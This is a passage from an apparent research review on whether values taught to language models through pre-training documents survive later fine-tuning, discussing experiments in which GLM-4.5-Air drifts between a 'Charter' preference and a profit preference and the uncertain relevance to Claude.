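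This could explain some of the disagreement between studies. The Charter was new to the models, so documents could establish it easily, but the old preference for profit remained. With unrelated documents and ambiguous examples, GLM-4.5-Air already chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's, and 164 examples were enough to bring that preference back. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because 164 examples in favour of the Charter also cut the profit choices of the model trained on profit documents from 92 to 46 per cent.

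A weaker form of the gap hypothesis still holds. Pre-training sets a default for choices that the fine-tuning data leaves open, and training on documents can change that default. But fine-tuning also affects choices that its examples never demonstrate. The missing Python 4 rules show this, as does Brazilek and Tidmarsh's finding that unrelated instruction examples removed a model's compassion towards animals. A developer therefore can't assume that behaviour taught through documents will survive fine-tuning on examples that don't address it.

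It is unknown how far this applies to Claude. Baines and colleagues mostly did one training run per condition, used a few families of open models, and expect leading companies to have better methods than the published ones. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents with demonstrations and RL that all favoured the same behaviour, and midtraining in the shipping world also worked best when all the training agreed in this way. They did not report what happens when a small part of the later training favours something else.
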